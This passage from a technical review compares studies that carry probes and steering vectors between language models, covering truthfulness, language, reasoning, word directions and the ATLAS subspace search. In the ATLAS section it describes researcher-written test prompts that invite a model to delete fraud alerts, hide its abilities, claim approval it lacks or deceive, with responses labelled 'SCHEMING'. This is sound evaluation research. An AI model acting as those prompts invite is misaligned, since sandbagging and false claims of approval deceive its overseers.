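They steered along this direction and counted how often an error turned into "I don't know". The effect was largest on uncertain errors, meaning those where none of the six answers was correct and the wrong main answer recurred in at most two of the samples. The next table gives the rise in abstention on these errors in percentage points. The last column subtracts the random direction's effect from both the carried and the native effect before dividing one by the other. Its values are approximate because the random effects are rounded to whole points.

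| Source → target | Carried | Native | Random | Carried / native | Same, above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 12.0 | 30.1 | 9 | 40% | 14% |
| Llama → Gemma | 10.4 | 18.3 | 1 | 57% | 54% |
| Qwen → Llama | 13.2 | 44.4 | 7 | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 7.3 | 18.3 | 1 | 40% | 36% |
| Gemma → Llama | 14.4 | 44.4 | 7 | 32% | 20% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 23.9 | 30.1 | 9 | 79% | 71% |

Correcting for the effect of a random direction removes most of the apparent transfer from Llama to Qwen, and more than a third of it in the two pairs with Llama as the target. Qwen made 123 uncertain errors, so the difference between Llama's direction and a random one is about four questions. The carried probes for "unknown" kept 89 to 96 per cent of the native probes' above-chance AUROC, so transfer worked much better for reading than for steering in this test.

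A random direction raises abstention because any disturbance easily changes uncertain answers. For truthfulness and sentiment, a random direction should be about as likely to lower them as to raise them, so the lack of a random steering control is less serious. Testing a few random directions would still have shown how much the effects vary by chance.

The native directions were fairly selective. They raised abstention on confident errors, where the wrong answer recurred in at least four samples, by only 2 to 5 points, and made the models decline 1 to 7 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly. Steering only the questions flagged by a probe reduced that share in Qwen from 3 to 0.8 per cent while keeping 84 per cent of the benefit. This worked less well in the other two models. Sadeghi and Becker combined a probe with steering only within the same model, so it is unknown whether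 a carried probe and a carried direction would work together.

### Language steering between two sizes of Gemma

At least four groups carried steering vectors between language models in 2025: Bello and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues. Bello and colleagues proposed using small models to steer large ones. Huang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used least-squares maps, according to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026). These studies mostly judge a carried vector by the behaviour it produces. They can't show whether probes transfer better than steering vectors, because that would require carrying both between the same models.

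Chen and colleagues carried both, but between different pairs of models. For steering, they tried to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B reply in another language. They took 100 pairs of sentences from EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and subtracted the average activation on the English tokens from the average on the other language's tokens. They normalized the result to a unit vector v, carried it with the affine stitch and normalized it again.

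To steer, they replaced each activation h with

h + (z − h · v) v

where z is the average of h · v on text in the desired language. This sets the activation's component along v to the value typical of that language, so a token that already has it gets no push. The test used 163 prompts that did not ask for a reply in that language, with text from a different source than the sentences behind the vector.

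The carried vectors clearly worked on average across languages, but that average describes few individual languages. Chen and colleagues divided each carried vector's success rate by the native vector's, and the ratios clustered near 0 and 1. The carried vector steered about as well as the native one for some languages and hardly at all for others. Semantic features split similarly in their sparse autoencoder experiments. More common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

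In addition to the map, the test required a value of z from the target model, which Chen and colleagues recomputed by running text in the desired language through it. Someone who can do that could compute a native vector from the same text and some English text. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the two models share directions more strongly than the claim that carrying them over saves work.

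### Step-by-step reasoning between model sizes

In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) carried directions for a more complex behaviour, step-by-step reasoning. They ran the same questions through a model with two prompts, one asking for only the final answer and one encouraging step-by-step reasoning, and computed a direction from the difference in activations. To carry it to another model in the same family, they reduced each model's activations to a few main directions of variation and fitted a small linear map between the reduced activations. They then added the carried direction at every layer of the second model.

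The next table gives the target model's accuracy, in per cent, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The first accuracy column is for a prompt that asks for only the answer, and the second is for the same prompt with the carried direction added. The last column is for a prompt that itself encourages reasoning.

| Source → target | Answer only | With carried direction | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
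| Qwen1.5: 7B → 14B | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen1.5: 14B → 7B | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| OLMo-2: 1B → 7B | 10.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 |
| OLMo-2: 13B → 7B | 10.0 | 36.1 | 53.8 |
| Gemma-2: 2B → 9B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| Gemma-2: 9B → 2B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 |

The two Gemma rows are the most informative. Gemma-2-2B gains little from reasoning step by step, yet its direction raised the 9B model's accuracy from 3 to 60 per cent. The small model can't have supplied the ability to solve the problems. The transferred direction probably makes a model write out the steps, which helps only if the model can already use them. The steered models also wrote longer answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues similarly conclude that the method brings out abilities a model already has but can't add new ones.

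In a second experiment, Balasubramanian and colleagues tried to transfer the effects of post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The direction was the difference between a post-trained model and its base model, both with a reasoning prompt. They estimated it either from a few examples of the test task or from a large set of different maths problems. Averaged over four maths benchmarks, the better version raised Qwen3-14B's score by 6.4 points and Qwen3-4B's by 4.3. The other version raised the 14B model's score by 1.8 points and lowered the 4B model's by 0.5.

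On one benchmark, the steered 14B base model scored 71.3, while its post-trained version scored 67.8. This comparison is weak because the post-trained 14B model scored below the post-trained 4B model on all four benchmarks. Something, possibly the test conditions, kept the post-trained 14B model's scores down.

The main results don't include a comparison with random directions. A random direction is very unlikely to explain a rise from 3 to 60 per cent, but it could explain part of a gain of a few points. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose the strength, the rank of the map and other settings on a development set, and such a search can find settings where even a meaningless vector helps. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) measured this effect within single models. After a search over layers, strengths and positions, random vectors came within 0.2 to 1.3 points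 of the real ones on a language-inference test. On maths problems in several languages, the real vectors scored 65.9 and random vectors of the same length scored 62.4. A fair control for the Qwen3 results would therefore have to tune the settings for random directions too.

### A rotation between word directions

Murphy and Brostow tested whether one model's steering directions for single words work in another. They didn't need contrasting texts to find these directions. For each model, they computed how small changes to the activation at one layer affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. This gives a matrix J, the averaged Jacobian. If u is the vector the model uses to score a word at its output, then

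v = Jᵀu

is the direction for that word at the earlier layer. Adding a small vector δ there changes the word's score, summed over the current and later positions, by about v · δ. Among all pushes of the same length, one along v raises the score most.

One study fitted a Procrustes map between two models' word directions using 6,000 words, then tested it on 300 others that share no stem with them. The test covered 56 ordered pairs among 17 language models from five families. It measured the pattern of side effects on 2,499 other words, since steering towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor".

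At mid-depth, the pattern from the direction carried by the rotation had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the pattern from the target's own direction. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, and a rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs scored no better than zero. In late layers, the rotation reached 0.72 and the linear map 0.78. Murphy and Brostow's headline figure of 92 per cent recovery compares the rotation with the linear map, not with the target's own direction.

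Much of this agreement comes from the shared output vocabulary. When they replaced J with the identity, making each direction the word's output vector, a linear map still reached 0.68. The layers in between add to the agreement.

The same procedure also carried word directions from language models into models that handle images:

| Target | Effect | Carried | Native | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
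| Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images | Names the new object in the steered half of a photo | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| SDXL, an image generator | Draws the new object instead of the one in the prompt | 55% | 89% | At most 0.2% |
| ImageNet classifiers | Rise in the object's score relative to other classes | 3.1 nats | 13.5 nats | 0.06 nats |

The classifiers are the most surprising case because they had learned only from images and class numbers. All 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model showed a positive effect in both directions. However, the carried directions had only 20 to 23 per cent of the native effect. Two-thirds of the rise also appeared in closely related classes, so a direction carried to a classifier mostly conveys the general kind of object.

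Steering Qwen3-VL also partly bypassed the image. On a plain grey picture, a vector meant to turn one object into another made the model name the new object 26 per cent of the time. On full images, rotations fitted on GloVe word vectors, which are built from word co-occurrence without a language model, reached 51 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the language models' directions. General similarities between word meanings therefore explain much, but not all, of the result.

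These tests have good controls, but they are narrower than the truthfulness tests. Anyone with access to the target model's weights can compute that model's direction for any word without labels, so there is no practical need to carry one over. The map was also fitted on thousands of word directions, the same kind of direction it was later used to carry. A rotation that works for "elephant" might not work for a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, which no single word represents.

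### Replacing a whole activation

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to transfer activations rather than a single direction. They ran each question through Pythia-160M, mapped its activations into the space of Pythia-410M, and inserted them while the larger model answered the same question. The 396 questions required combining several facts from a passage. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or phrase.

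The difference between this and ordinary steering is easiest to see in the errors. With steering, the target's own activation stays in place:

h_B → h_B + a M δ

Any error in the map affects only the added vector Mδ, and a small strength a limits the damage. With full replacement, the target loses its own activation:

h_B → M h_A + b

The inserted vector has to reproduce everything that later layers use, such as which word the token is, its role in the sentence and what came before it. All of the map's error enters the target network.

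With all activations scaled to length one, the vectors produced by Zhang and Xin's map had a cosine of about 0.97 with the target's own, which is excellent by the usual measure. But two unit vectors with that cosine are about 0.24 apart, so replacing an activation with its mapped version, even correctly rescaled, changes it by roughly a quarter of its length. By comparison, Sadeghi and Becker's standard steering vector in Llama and Qwen was a tenth of the activation's length and pointed in one chosen direction.

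| What Pythia-410M received | Share correct | Questions out of 396 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.0884 | 35 |
| A small amount of the mapped activation, added | 0.0926 | 37 |
| A blend containing 30 per cent of the mapped activation | 0.0488 | 19 |
| The mapped activation instead of its own | 0.0025 | 1 |
| The same, rescaled to the normal length | 0.0076 | 3 |
| The mapped activation for a different question | 0.0059 | 2 |
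| A random vector of normal length | 0.0000 | 0 |
| Its own activation, reinserted | 0.0884 | 35 |

The last row shows that the insertion procedure itself did no harm. Before rescaling, the mapped vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length barely helped. Activations for the wrong question did about as badly as those for the right one, so there is no sign that the larger model could use what the smaller one had computed about the question.

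Replacing activations clearly failed in this setup, but the result for adding them is much less informative. The gain of two questions is well within chance, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.4 to +1.3 percentage points. However, Zhang and Xin scaled the added vector by 0.01, so it was at most about 1 per cent as long as the activation it changed. A vector that small would probably have had little effect whatever it contained.

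The smaller model may also have had nothing useful to send. It received the same passage and question as the larger model, and when it sent a written summary instead, the larger model answered 33 questions correctly. Even in the best condition, fewer than a tenth of the answers were correct, so this task could hardly reveal a benefit.

The experiment also does not show that replacement must always fail. Chen and colleagues' hybrid models replace a whole activation too, and the one that starts in Pythia-70M and finishes in Pythia-160M still predicts text, though less well than either model alone. Their maps predict the original activations, including their lengths, while Zhang and Xin's map predicts activations that all have length one, which could partly explain the different outcomes.

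### Held-out data and controls compared

The studies differ most in what they kept away from the map and in what they compared the carried direction with.

| Study | What was held out | Main reference | Random or shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Test questions and reviews, and the concept while fitting the map | Native mean difference at equal side effect | Random direction, for "unknown" only |
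| Chen and colleagues | Test prompts from another dataset | Native vector | None in the main results |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Test questions, and in one maths setting the dataset | Reasoning prompt or post-trained model | None in the main results |
| Murphy and Brostow | Words or object classes | Native word direction | Both |
| Zhang and Xin | Layer and settings, fixed before the final run | Target without insertion | Both |

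Steering strength is the setting most likely to depend on information from the target. Sadeghi and Becker set the permitted side effect from the target's own mean difference, which requires target labels. This makes their comparison fair, but someone carrying a direction to a model without labels would need another way to choose the strength. Balasubramanian and colleagues' search on a development set has the same problem if it uses the correct answers. In their tests on language models, Murphy and Brostow set the strength by a fixed rule based on the typical length of the activations, which avoids tuning it for each word.

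Choosing the strength that works best can also make different directions look alike. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a study in which Agarwal (2026) carried a concept between five models, in all 20 ordered pairs, and used the best positive strength for each pair. The desired effect occurred in 71.0 per cent of cases with the carried direction, 68.0 per cent with the native one and 65.7 per cent in a baseline condition. The advantage of the carried direction was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Because the native direction scored only 2.3 percentage points above the baseline, the test could hardly have detected a failure to transfer.

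Before testing a direction in another model, it helps to check that it steers its own. *CogBias* (2026) extracted directions for four families of cognitive bias from Llama and Qwen models. In all eight combinations of model and bias family, the learned direction did not change the bias significantly more than vectors perpendicular to it, and random directions gave similar results. The paper also compares the two models' directions without a map between their activation spaces. It treats the near-zero cosines as a sign that steering vectors don't transfer, but unmatched coordinates would produce the same cosines even if both models represented the biases identically.

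The best evidence for carrying a behaviour between model families therefore comes from Sadeghi and Becker's three target models and from the refusal, sentiment and emotion directions that Kim and Han rebuilt in Mistral-7B. All four target models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters.

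## Anchored retargeting: searching a target for a frozen source subspace

In *ATLAS*, Seneque and colleagues tried retargeting, an alternative to fitted maps and anchor coordinates. They fixed a subspace in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, then searched Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini for its closest counterpart, without fitting a general map between the two models. The search rules are stricter than most, but the tests do not rule out a simpler explanation for the main positive result.

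### The source anchor in Gemma

The subspace comes from training Gemma to follow a "constitution" of written principles. *ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method. The group, at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, took principles such as "Do not misrepresent any perspective" from the broadcaster's editorial policies. Each training prompt contained one principle and a question, and the model had to put its reasoning and answer in separate tags. The basic reward checked only the tags. Further terms favoured replies that were more likely given the prompt's principle than given other principles. The training changed only a LoRA adapter, so switching the adapter off restores the original Gemma.

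*ATLAS* uses that switch to subtract Gemma's activations with the adapter off from those with it on, for the same tokens, which shows what the training changed. The tags let the researchers study reasoning, late reasoning and answer tokens separately. The source anchor is the subspace they found for the reasoning tokens at training checkpoint 2,250. This anchor is a fixed subspace in one model, unlike the anchor examples that other studies run through both models.

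The subspace was detectable in 310 of 320 responses, including all 84 whose score flipped. This is weaker evidence of a link to behaviour than it looks, because a subspace detectable in 97 per cent of responses would be detected in all 84 flipped ones about 5 per cent of the time by chance. The subspace also moved slightly more in the responses that flipped, by 0.0385 in chordal distance (the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles).

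Seneque and colleagues carried forward a wider family of related subspaces, grouped into 11 packages, rather than just the one at the anchor, because editing the compact subspace alone had not produced the expected effect on behaviour. The family's extent depends on the freezing procedure, and variants of it recovered only six packages and shifted the core towards the answer tokens. A broad family is also easier to match in another model than a single subspace, so a match is weaker evidence.

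### A search among six candidates

The search in Phi followed a fixed sequence:

1. Freeze the family in Gemma before scoring anything in Phi.
2. List the candidate sites in advance. There were six: layers 23, 24 and 25, each with reasoning or late-reasoning tokens.
3. Compare the candidates on 64 reviewed responses, ranking them first by how well they preserve the source's local geometry and only then by how strongly they separate the responses.
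4. Freeze the winner, which was layer 24 with reasoning tokens, and score it on new responses.

This leaves little room to find a good result by trying many places. The researchers chose a candidate that did not have the highest separation score of the six.

However, layer 24 was chosen in a corrected rerun, after an earlier analysis had scored the same 128 final-test responses at another of the six sites. The rerun may not have used those results, but the responses were no longer fully held out. Some tables in the paper still describe the chosen site as late reasoning, and one places it at layer 23.

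The choice of layers may also have been unfavourable. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, according to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), and Phi-4 Mini has 32, according to Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). Several of the source families have 23 or 24 in their names, apparently for layers near the end of Gemma, but layers 23 and 24 are only about three-quarters of the way through Phi. Seneque and colleagues found related activity around Phi's layer 28, which is closer in relative depth to those Gemma layers but was not among the six candidates.

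### The rules for exact identity

A match counts as exact identity only if it passes two kinds of test on the same responses. The orientation test requires the mean and largest principal angles to stay within set limits. The test of position and spread requires a normalised squared Wasserstein distance of at most 0.55 and a normalised energy distance of at most 0.65. A match counts as redistribution, meaning a shifted counterpart, if it passes only the orientation test and has a positive behavioural result.

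The angle test can't directly compare a subspace in Gemma with one in Phi because the models have different widths, 1,152 and 3,072 dimensions. Principal angles are defined only between subspaces of the same space. *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* (2014) extends distances based on these angles to pairs such as a line and a plane, but both must still lie in the same n-dimensional space. Measuring angles between Gemma and Phi subspaces therefore requires putting both into a shared space first.

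There are several ways to compare the orientation of subspaces across two models, and they test different things. A Procrustes map would give an angle between the two subspaces, but it requires the kind of fitted map that retargeting avoids. Both models could instead be described by a small set of shared coordinates, but the result would depend on the coordinates chosen. A third option is to measure an angle within each model, for example between its subspaces under two prompts, and check whether the two angles are similar. Two models could pass this last test even if their subspaces had nothing else in common. The results tables in *ATLAS* do not identify the common space used for the angles, so a pass on orientation is hard to interpret.

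The distances have a different problem. The detailed figures for Phi compare its activations under two constitutions, or at two layers, so they all lie within one model:

| Comparison within Phi | Squared Wasserstein (limit 0.55) | Energy distance (limit 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| Two constitutions, reasoning | 1.72–1.78 | 1.43–1.46 |
| Two constitutions, late reasoning | 1.02–1.07 | 0.23–0.24 |
| Layers 24 and 25, reasoning | 0.020 | 0.011 |
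| Layers 23 and 25, reasoning | 0.076 | 0.029 |
| Layers 23 and 24, late reasoning | 0.017 | 0.004 |

Seneque and colleagues attribute the failure of exact identity mainly to the distances in the first two rows. But these distances show that Phi's activations differ between two prompts, which doesn't establish whether they occupy the same region as Gemma's. The exact identity requirement also conflicts with the main behavioural test, which succeeds only if activations under the two constitutions are easy to tell apart.

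The last three rows are positive controls, which show that the distances are small when two sets of activations are nearly the same. But adjacent layers of one model are an easy case, because each layer adds only a little to the residual stream. A rotated copy of Gemma would be a better control, since the correct answer would be known and the method would have to find it across different coordinates.

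### What the frozen site separated

Phi kept its original weights, and only the prompt changed. In one condition the prompt contained the informative constitution from the Gemma work, and in the other it contained a control constitution called "null-random". The researchers wrote the test prompts. Some asked for harmful actions, such as deleting fraud alerts before review. Others invited the model to hide its abilities or claim an approval it did not have.

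The main test compared 32 responses from each of two conditions. Scores at the frozen site separated the conditions with an AUC of 0.984 (95 per cent interval 0.952 to 1.000). None of the 21 control surfaces, which used random, null or perpendicular directions, had an AUC above 0.669. A second test at the same site, on honesty and deception, gave an AUC of 0.622 (interval 0.441 to 0.785). The interval includes 0.5, the chance level, and the AUC did not beat the strongest controls.

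The interval around 0.984 is probably too narrow, because the responses are not independent. They come from only 16 distinct items, each with an original, a paraphrase and a matched control version. The paper's permutation test gives p = 0.03125, or 1/32. With 64 independent responses, such a high AUC would give a far smaller p-value, so the test probably allowed few rearrangements. Beating all 21 controls corresponds to a p-value of 1/22, or about 0.045.

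The 0.984 also can't be compared with the retention figures for carried probes. A Gemma vector can't be applied to Phi's activations without a map, so the direction scored in Phi must come from Phi itself, probably from the 64 discovery responses. Gemma was used only to help choose the site, so the result is closer to a native probe's than to a carried probe's.

A single reviewer labelled the responses by hand because the automatic rule relied on opening labels such as "ALIGNED:" or "SCHEMING:", and a reply can begin with the right label and still do the wrong thing. The reviewer changed 41 of the 64 automatic labels in the main test and 32 of the 64 in the second. The reviewer could see each response's constitution and automatic label, but not the continuous scores used to rank the sites. Without a second reviewer, there is no way to estimate how many of the label changes another person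 would have reversed.

### Prompt text as an alternative explanation

The two conditions use different prompt text, and a language model's activations depend on everything in its prompt. A direction could therefore separate the conditions just by reflecting which constitution is present, regardless of what the model then does. The random controls' low scores don't rule this out, because they show only that most directions don't reflect the difference strongly, and the researchers had picked this site partly because it separated the conditions.

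*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) shows how easy such a signal is to find. The study combined 100 questions with 19 system prompts in five categories, then trained a classifier at each layer to predict the category from how the activations differed from those under a baseline prompt. The category was linearly decodable at every layer, but the overall arrangement of the activations changed only at particular layers. The study concludes that the model registers safety prompts without acting on them deeply.

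In *ATLAS*, Phi's behaviour differed much less between conditions than its activations did. Phi gave the desired kind of reply to 20 of 24 harmful-action prompts under the informative constitution and 17 of 24 under the control. On the scheming prompts, it did so for 23 and 15 of 24. These counts cover 48 responses per condition, which is not exactly the set used in the main test. Distinguishing the conditions from these outcomes alone would give an AUC of about 0.61. The frozen site's AUC of 0.984 therefore reflects something besides whether the reply was good or bad, and the prompt text is an obvious candidate.

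In the second test, 30 of 32 replies were as desired under the informative constitution and 22 of 32 under the control. Those outcomes alone would give an AUC of 0.625, so on honesty the site's scores, with an AUC of 0.622, separated the conditions no better than the replies did.

Other experiments in the paper support the same conclusion. Altering the prompts changed the geometric category of about 30 per cent of the responses and the local role of about half, but flipped only 3 to 6 per cent of the final scores. In a follow-up to the multiple-choice tests, the researchers removed the constitution text from Phi's prompts, and the separation disappeared. Without that text, both conditions give the same model the same input, so the separation could hardly have persisted. The researchers nonetheless treat its disappearance as evidence that the effect depends on the prompt.

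A cleaner test would hold the constitution fixed and check whether the site separates good replies from bad ones. Under the control constitution, 16 of the 48 replies were bad, which is enough variation for a first attempt. Testing several paraphrases of each constitution would also help, because a direction that tracks meaning should give similar scores to all paraphrases of the same constitution.

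### Editing the subspaces

If a subspace mediates a behaviour, changing the activations inside it should be enough to change the behaviour. In Gemma, an edit at the compact source anchor lowered the outcome by 0.057 relative to no edit. An edit perpendicular to the anchor had the same effect, and a random edit had none. The paper therefore does not claim that the compact subspace is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

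Edits in Phi also had very little effect. Editing one set of related sites raised the score by 0.04, entirely because of a single response, and editing the simplest site alone did equally well. When the researchers edited a larger bundle and then removed its members one at a time, no version changed the behaviour. In a comparison using regenerated replies, 6 improved, 7 got worse and 11 stayed the same.

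These small tests could have missed a modest effect. They still make the Phi result much weaker evidence than a successful steering experiment such as Kim and Han's, where rebuilt directions changed refusal rates in Mistral-7B.

### Failure on multiple-choice questions

The multiple-choice tests had eight times as many responses as the main free-text test, with 256 per condition. They ranked the conditions the wrong way round:

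| Site | AUC | Mean gap between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original site, reasoning tokens | 0.434 | −0.49 |
| New site after adding answer tokens to the search | 0.452 | −0.34 |

If the responses were independent, the standard error near chance would be about 0.026, so the first result is probably a real reversal. The second is also below chance, though less clearly. Neither site did better than the random and perpendicular controls.

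Seneque and colleagues tried several ways to rescue the result. They corrected the record of which source family to use and added answer tokens to the search, which moved the chosen site within layer 24. They also looked for a subset of questions with a positive result. The best paired subset reached 0.53 but no longer passed either geometric test. To its credit, the paper reports these attempts as failures.

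A further analysis used Phi's activations themselves instead of differences between them. Under the informative constitution, 110 of 192 responses fell within the frozen source region, compared with none of 192 under the control. No response met the strict standard for a match.

Nearly all the rejections (268 of 274) were for distance from the region's centre, but the angles were poor too. The mean normalised angle was 2.04 under the informative constitution and 2.25 under the control, and the mean normalised distances were 3.48 and 7.10. If 1 is the limit, the mean angles were about twice what the rule allows. A response that failed both tests presumably counted only as a distance rejection. The contrast between 110 and zero is again between two prompts.

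### The mouse-cortex test

The group also applied the frozen family to mouse recordings from *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues, 2022). In the task, a mouse felt the position of a pole with its whiskers, waited about a second for a sound, and then licked left or right for water. Silicon probes recorded 23 to 43 neurons at a time in a frontal area that mice need for this kind of decision.

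*ATLAS* held out one mouse at a time and fixed the scoring rules using the others. The mean AUC over the five held-out mice was 0.72, with individual scores of 0.54, 0.57, 0.69, 0.78 and 1.00. Without the best mouse, the mean is about 0.65. All five mice had a positive gap, which gives p = 0.031, the smallest value this test can produce with five animals.

The researchers used the mouse counterpart of late reasoning because it best matched the source's geometry, as their rule required. They reported its result even though the counterpart of reasoning reached a higher figure, 0.82.

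It is much harder to say what 0.72 measures. The paper defines the contrast under test as "the frozen bridge score on the source-conditioned family contrast", which does not identify anything the mice did. Some separation is also unsurprising in this brain area, because Yang and colleagues used simple linear methods on the neurons' activity to decode the pole's position, the animal's choice and whether it received a reward.

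A supporting analysis gives further reason to doubt that the mouse result supports a link with Gemma. The informative constitution and the null-random control both reached a mean AUC of 0.85 on the mouse data, so whatever the method finds in the mice is not specific to the constitution whose effects it was meant to trace.

The mice also did better than Phi on the identity tests. All five passed on orientation, and four also passed on position and spread, both of which Phi failed. Read literally, the rules would classify those four mice as having exact identity with a subspace from a language model. Seneque and colleagues reject that reading, classify all five as redistribution, and deny that the result shows any shared meaning between the model and the brain. Their caution is sensible, but if a mouse passes more of the tests than another language model does, the tests probably measure something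 much less specific than a shared subspace.

### The case for a shifted counterpart

Seneque and colleagues argue that the Phi result is too strong to be noise but falls short of exact identity. The site came from a short list fixed in advance, it separated the conditions far better than any of the 21 controls, and its local geometry passed the orientation test, but its position and spread did not match. They conclude that the same family recurs in Phi with its data in a different place, and that individual sites within the family play different roles. On this view, one site can be the most useful for an intervention while another is the most faithful match to Gemma.

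They do not claim exact identity, a causal role for the subspace in Phi, or a deployable monitor. They treat the multiple-choice tests as the boundary of the result, because a signal can exist near the expected place without passing all the tests. They report structural matches on science questions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B but count these only as supporting evidence, and the Qwen match had no positive causal result. Phi is therefore the only language model with a full test.

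The geometric verdict does not distinguish successes from failures, which weakens the argument. Both multiple-choice sites in the table received the same verdict as the main Phi site, a match with redistribution, even though their behavioural results had the wrong sign. The positive conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the AUC of 0.984, which may reflect the wording of the prompt.

As a control, repeating the search over the same six sites in Phi with an unrelated frozen family, such as one for sentiment or programming language, would test the link to Gemma directly. If the search again found a site that separated the two constitutions almost perfectly, the original Gemma subspace would have contributed nothing. If only the original family led to such a site, we would have much better reason to call that site a shifted counterpart.

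## Experiments on why carried directions fail

A carried probe can fail because of the probe, the map, the labels, the anchor texts or the alarm threshold, and a poor result on the target rarely shows which was responsible. Alpman and Altun made the most detailed attempt to separate these causes, mostly using the six models and four main tasks from their transfer tests. They set a decision rule before each main experiment, and several of their explanations failed the tests.

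### Probes that rely on quiet directions

On XSTest and MATH-500, mean differences transferred clearly better than logistic regressions. Alpman and Altun first suspected that logistic regression puts too much weight outside the main directions in which the 600 anchor sentences vary. If so, probes with more of their weight inside those directions should have transferred better, but the correlation between the two was only 0.01. Removing the part of each probe outside those directions raised the AUROC by 0.066 on TruthfulQA but lowered it by 0.091 on XSTest and 0.121 on MATH-500, so they dropped this explanation.

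Their next suspect was the covariance adjustment, which logistic regression makes implicitly. They tested it with a family of probes that runs from almost full adjustment to none:

w(γ) = ((1 − γ)Σ + γτI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the mean difference, Σ is the within-class covariance, τ is the average variance per dimension and I is the identity matrix. At γ = 1 the probe is the mean difference. Near γ = 0 it is close to the Fisher discriminant, which gives large weights to quiet axes, along which activations vary little.

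Each cell below gives the median AUROC of the carried probe, then that of a native probe with the same γ, for the first 12 model pairs.

| Task | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 | Retention, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.940 / 0.965 | 0.964 / 0.974 | 0.973 / 0.980 | 0.978 / 0.980 | 94% → 99% |
| XSTest | 0.866 / 0.916 | 0.898 / 0.937 | 0.930 / 0.957 | 0.970 / 0.976 | 88% → 99% |
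| TruthfulQA | 0.602 / 0.853 | 0.739 / 0.929 | 0.813 / 0.931 | 0.824 / 0.873 | 28% → 86% |
| MATH-500 | 0.608 / 0.736 | 0.614 / 0.750 | 0.669 / 0.778 | 0.776 / 0.787 | 48% → 95% |

The carried probes improved at every step on all four tasks. On TruthfulQA, however, the last part of the rise in retention overstates the improvement. Retention rises from about 73 to 86 per cent between γ = 0.9 and γ = 1, mostly because the native probe's AUROC falls by 0.058. The carried probe's AUROC rises by only 0.011.

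Axes with little variance transfer badly for two reasons. The first is that texts' positions along them match less well between models. Alpman and Altun carried each principal axis of the source model's within-class covariance to the target and checked whether held-out texts had similar positions along it in both models. In all 120 combinations of model pair and task, positions tended to match better along axes with more variance.

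The second reason is that the source's low-variance axes don't keep their low variance after transfer. For the same mean difference, an axis with a tenth of the variance gets ten times the weight, which is sensible only if its variance stays low. In a separate run halfway through the models, variance along the lowest-variance quarter of the source's axes grew by a factor of roughly 3 to 7 relative to the highest-variance quarter after transfer. Weights that were safe in the source would then amplify noise in the target.

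### Why tuning on the source misleads

Logistic regression has a setting much like γ, which is the strength of its penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty brings its direction closer to the mean difference. Researchers usually set the penalty by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best predictions on held-out texts. If those texts come from the source model, cross-validation favours quiet directions that work in that model and can't show that they will fail in others.

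The probes that Alpman and Altun tuned this way had cosine similarities of only 0.34 to 0.52 with the mean difference. After transfer, these probes scored 0.91 on XSTest and 0.70 on MATH-500, while mean differences scored 0.97 and 0.78. Someone with labelled data for a second model could choose the penalty by testing how well the probe transfers to that model, much as Bakker and Louizos chose among source probes.

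Alpman and Altun also predicted that logistic regression would catch up as the source training set grew. It did not meet their criterion on any of the four tasks, and its disadvantage on XSTest grew from 0.034 to 0.064.

A follow-up experiment fixed γ at 0.1 on TruthfulQA and increased the training set from 30 to 300 examples. The native AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89, but the carried AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.62, probably because more data lets the probe exploit finer details of the source model. More source data harmed only some probes. The mean difference improved slightly, from 0.797 to 0.806, and a tuned logistic regression improved from 0.78 with 50 examples to 0.80 with 300.

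Part of the failure on XSTest is unrelated to changing models. When the JailbreakBench training set grew from 50 to 200 examples, even native logistic probes' XSTest scores fell from 0.979 to 0.958, because cross-validation chose a weaker penalty that suited JailbreakBench better than XSTest.

The mean difference is not always a reliable default. Sadeghi and Becker's best truthfulness probes were near γ = 0.5 and had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97, while the mean difference was nearly useless as a probe in Gemma-3-12B. After transfer, their adjusted truthfulness probes retained 81 to 91 per cent, compared with about 56 per cent at γ = 0.5 in the table.

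The number of anchors may explain much of this difference, since Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps on 12,800 texts and the probes in the table relied on 600. When Alpman and Altun increased their anchors from 600 to 20,000, tuned logistic probes improved from 0.82 to 0.86 over the four tasks, while mean differences gained only about 0.01. More anchors seem to make covariance adjustment less risky.

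### Maps that fit better and transfer worse

If the models disagree even along their main directions, a more flexible map might correct the disagreement. Alpman and Altun compared Procrustes with five alternatives. Whitened rotation rescales the axes to similar variance and then rotates. Ridge regression is an ordinary linear map, while kernel ridge is a nonlinear regression based on similarity to the anchor texts. The other two maps use small neural networks, one to correct the errors of Procrustes and one to learn the whole map.

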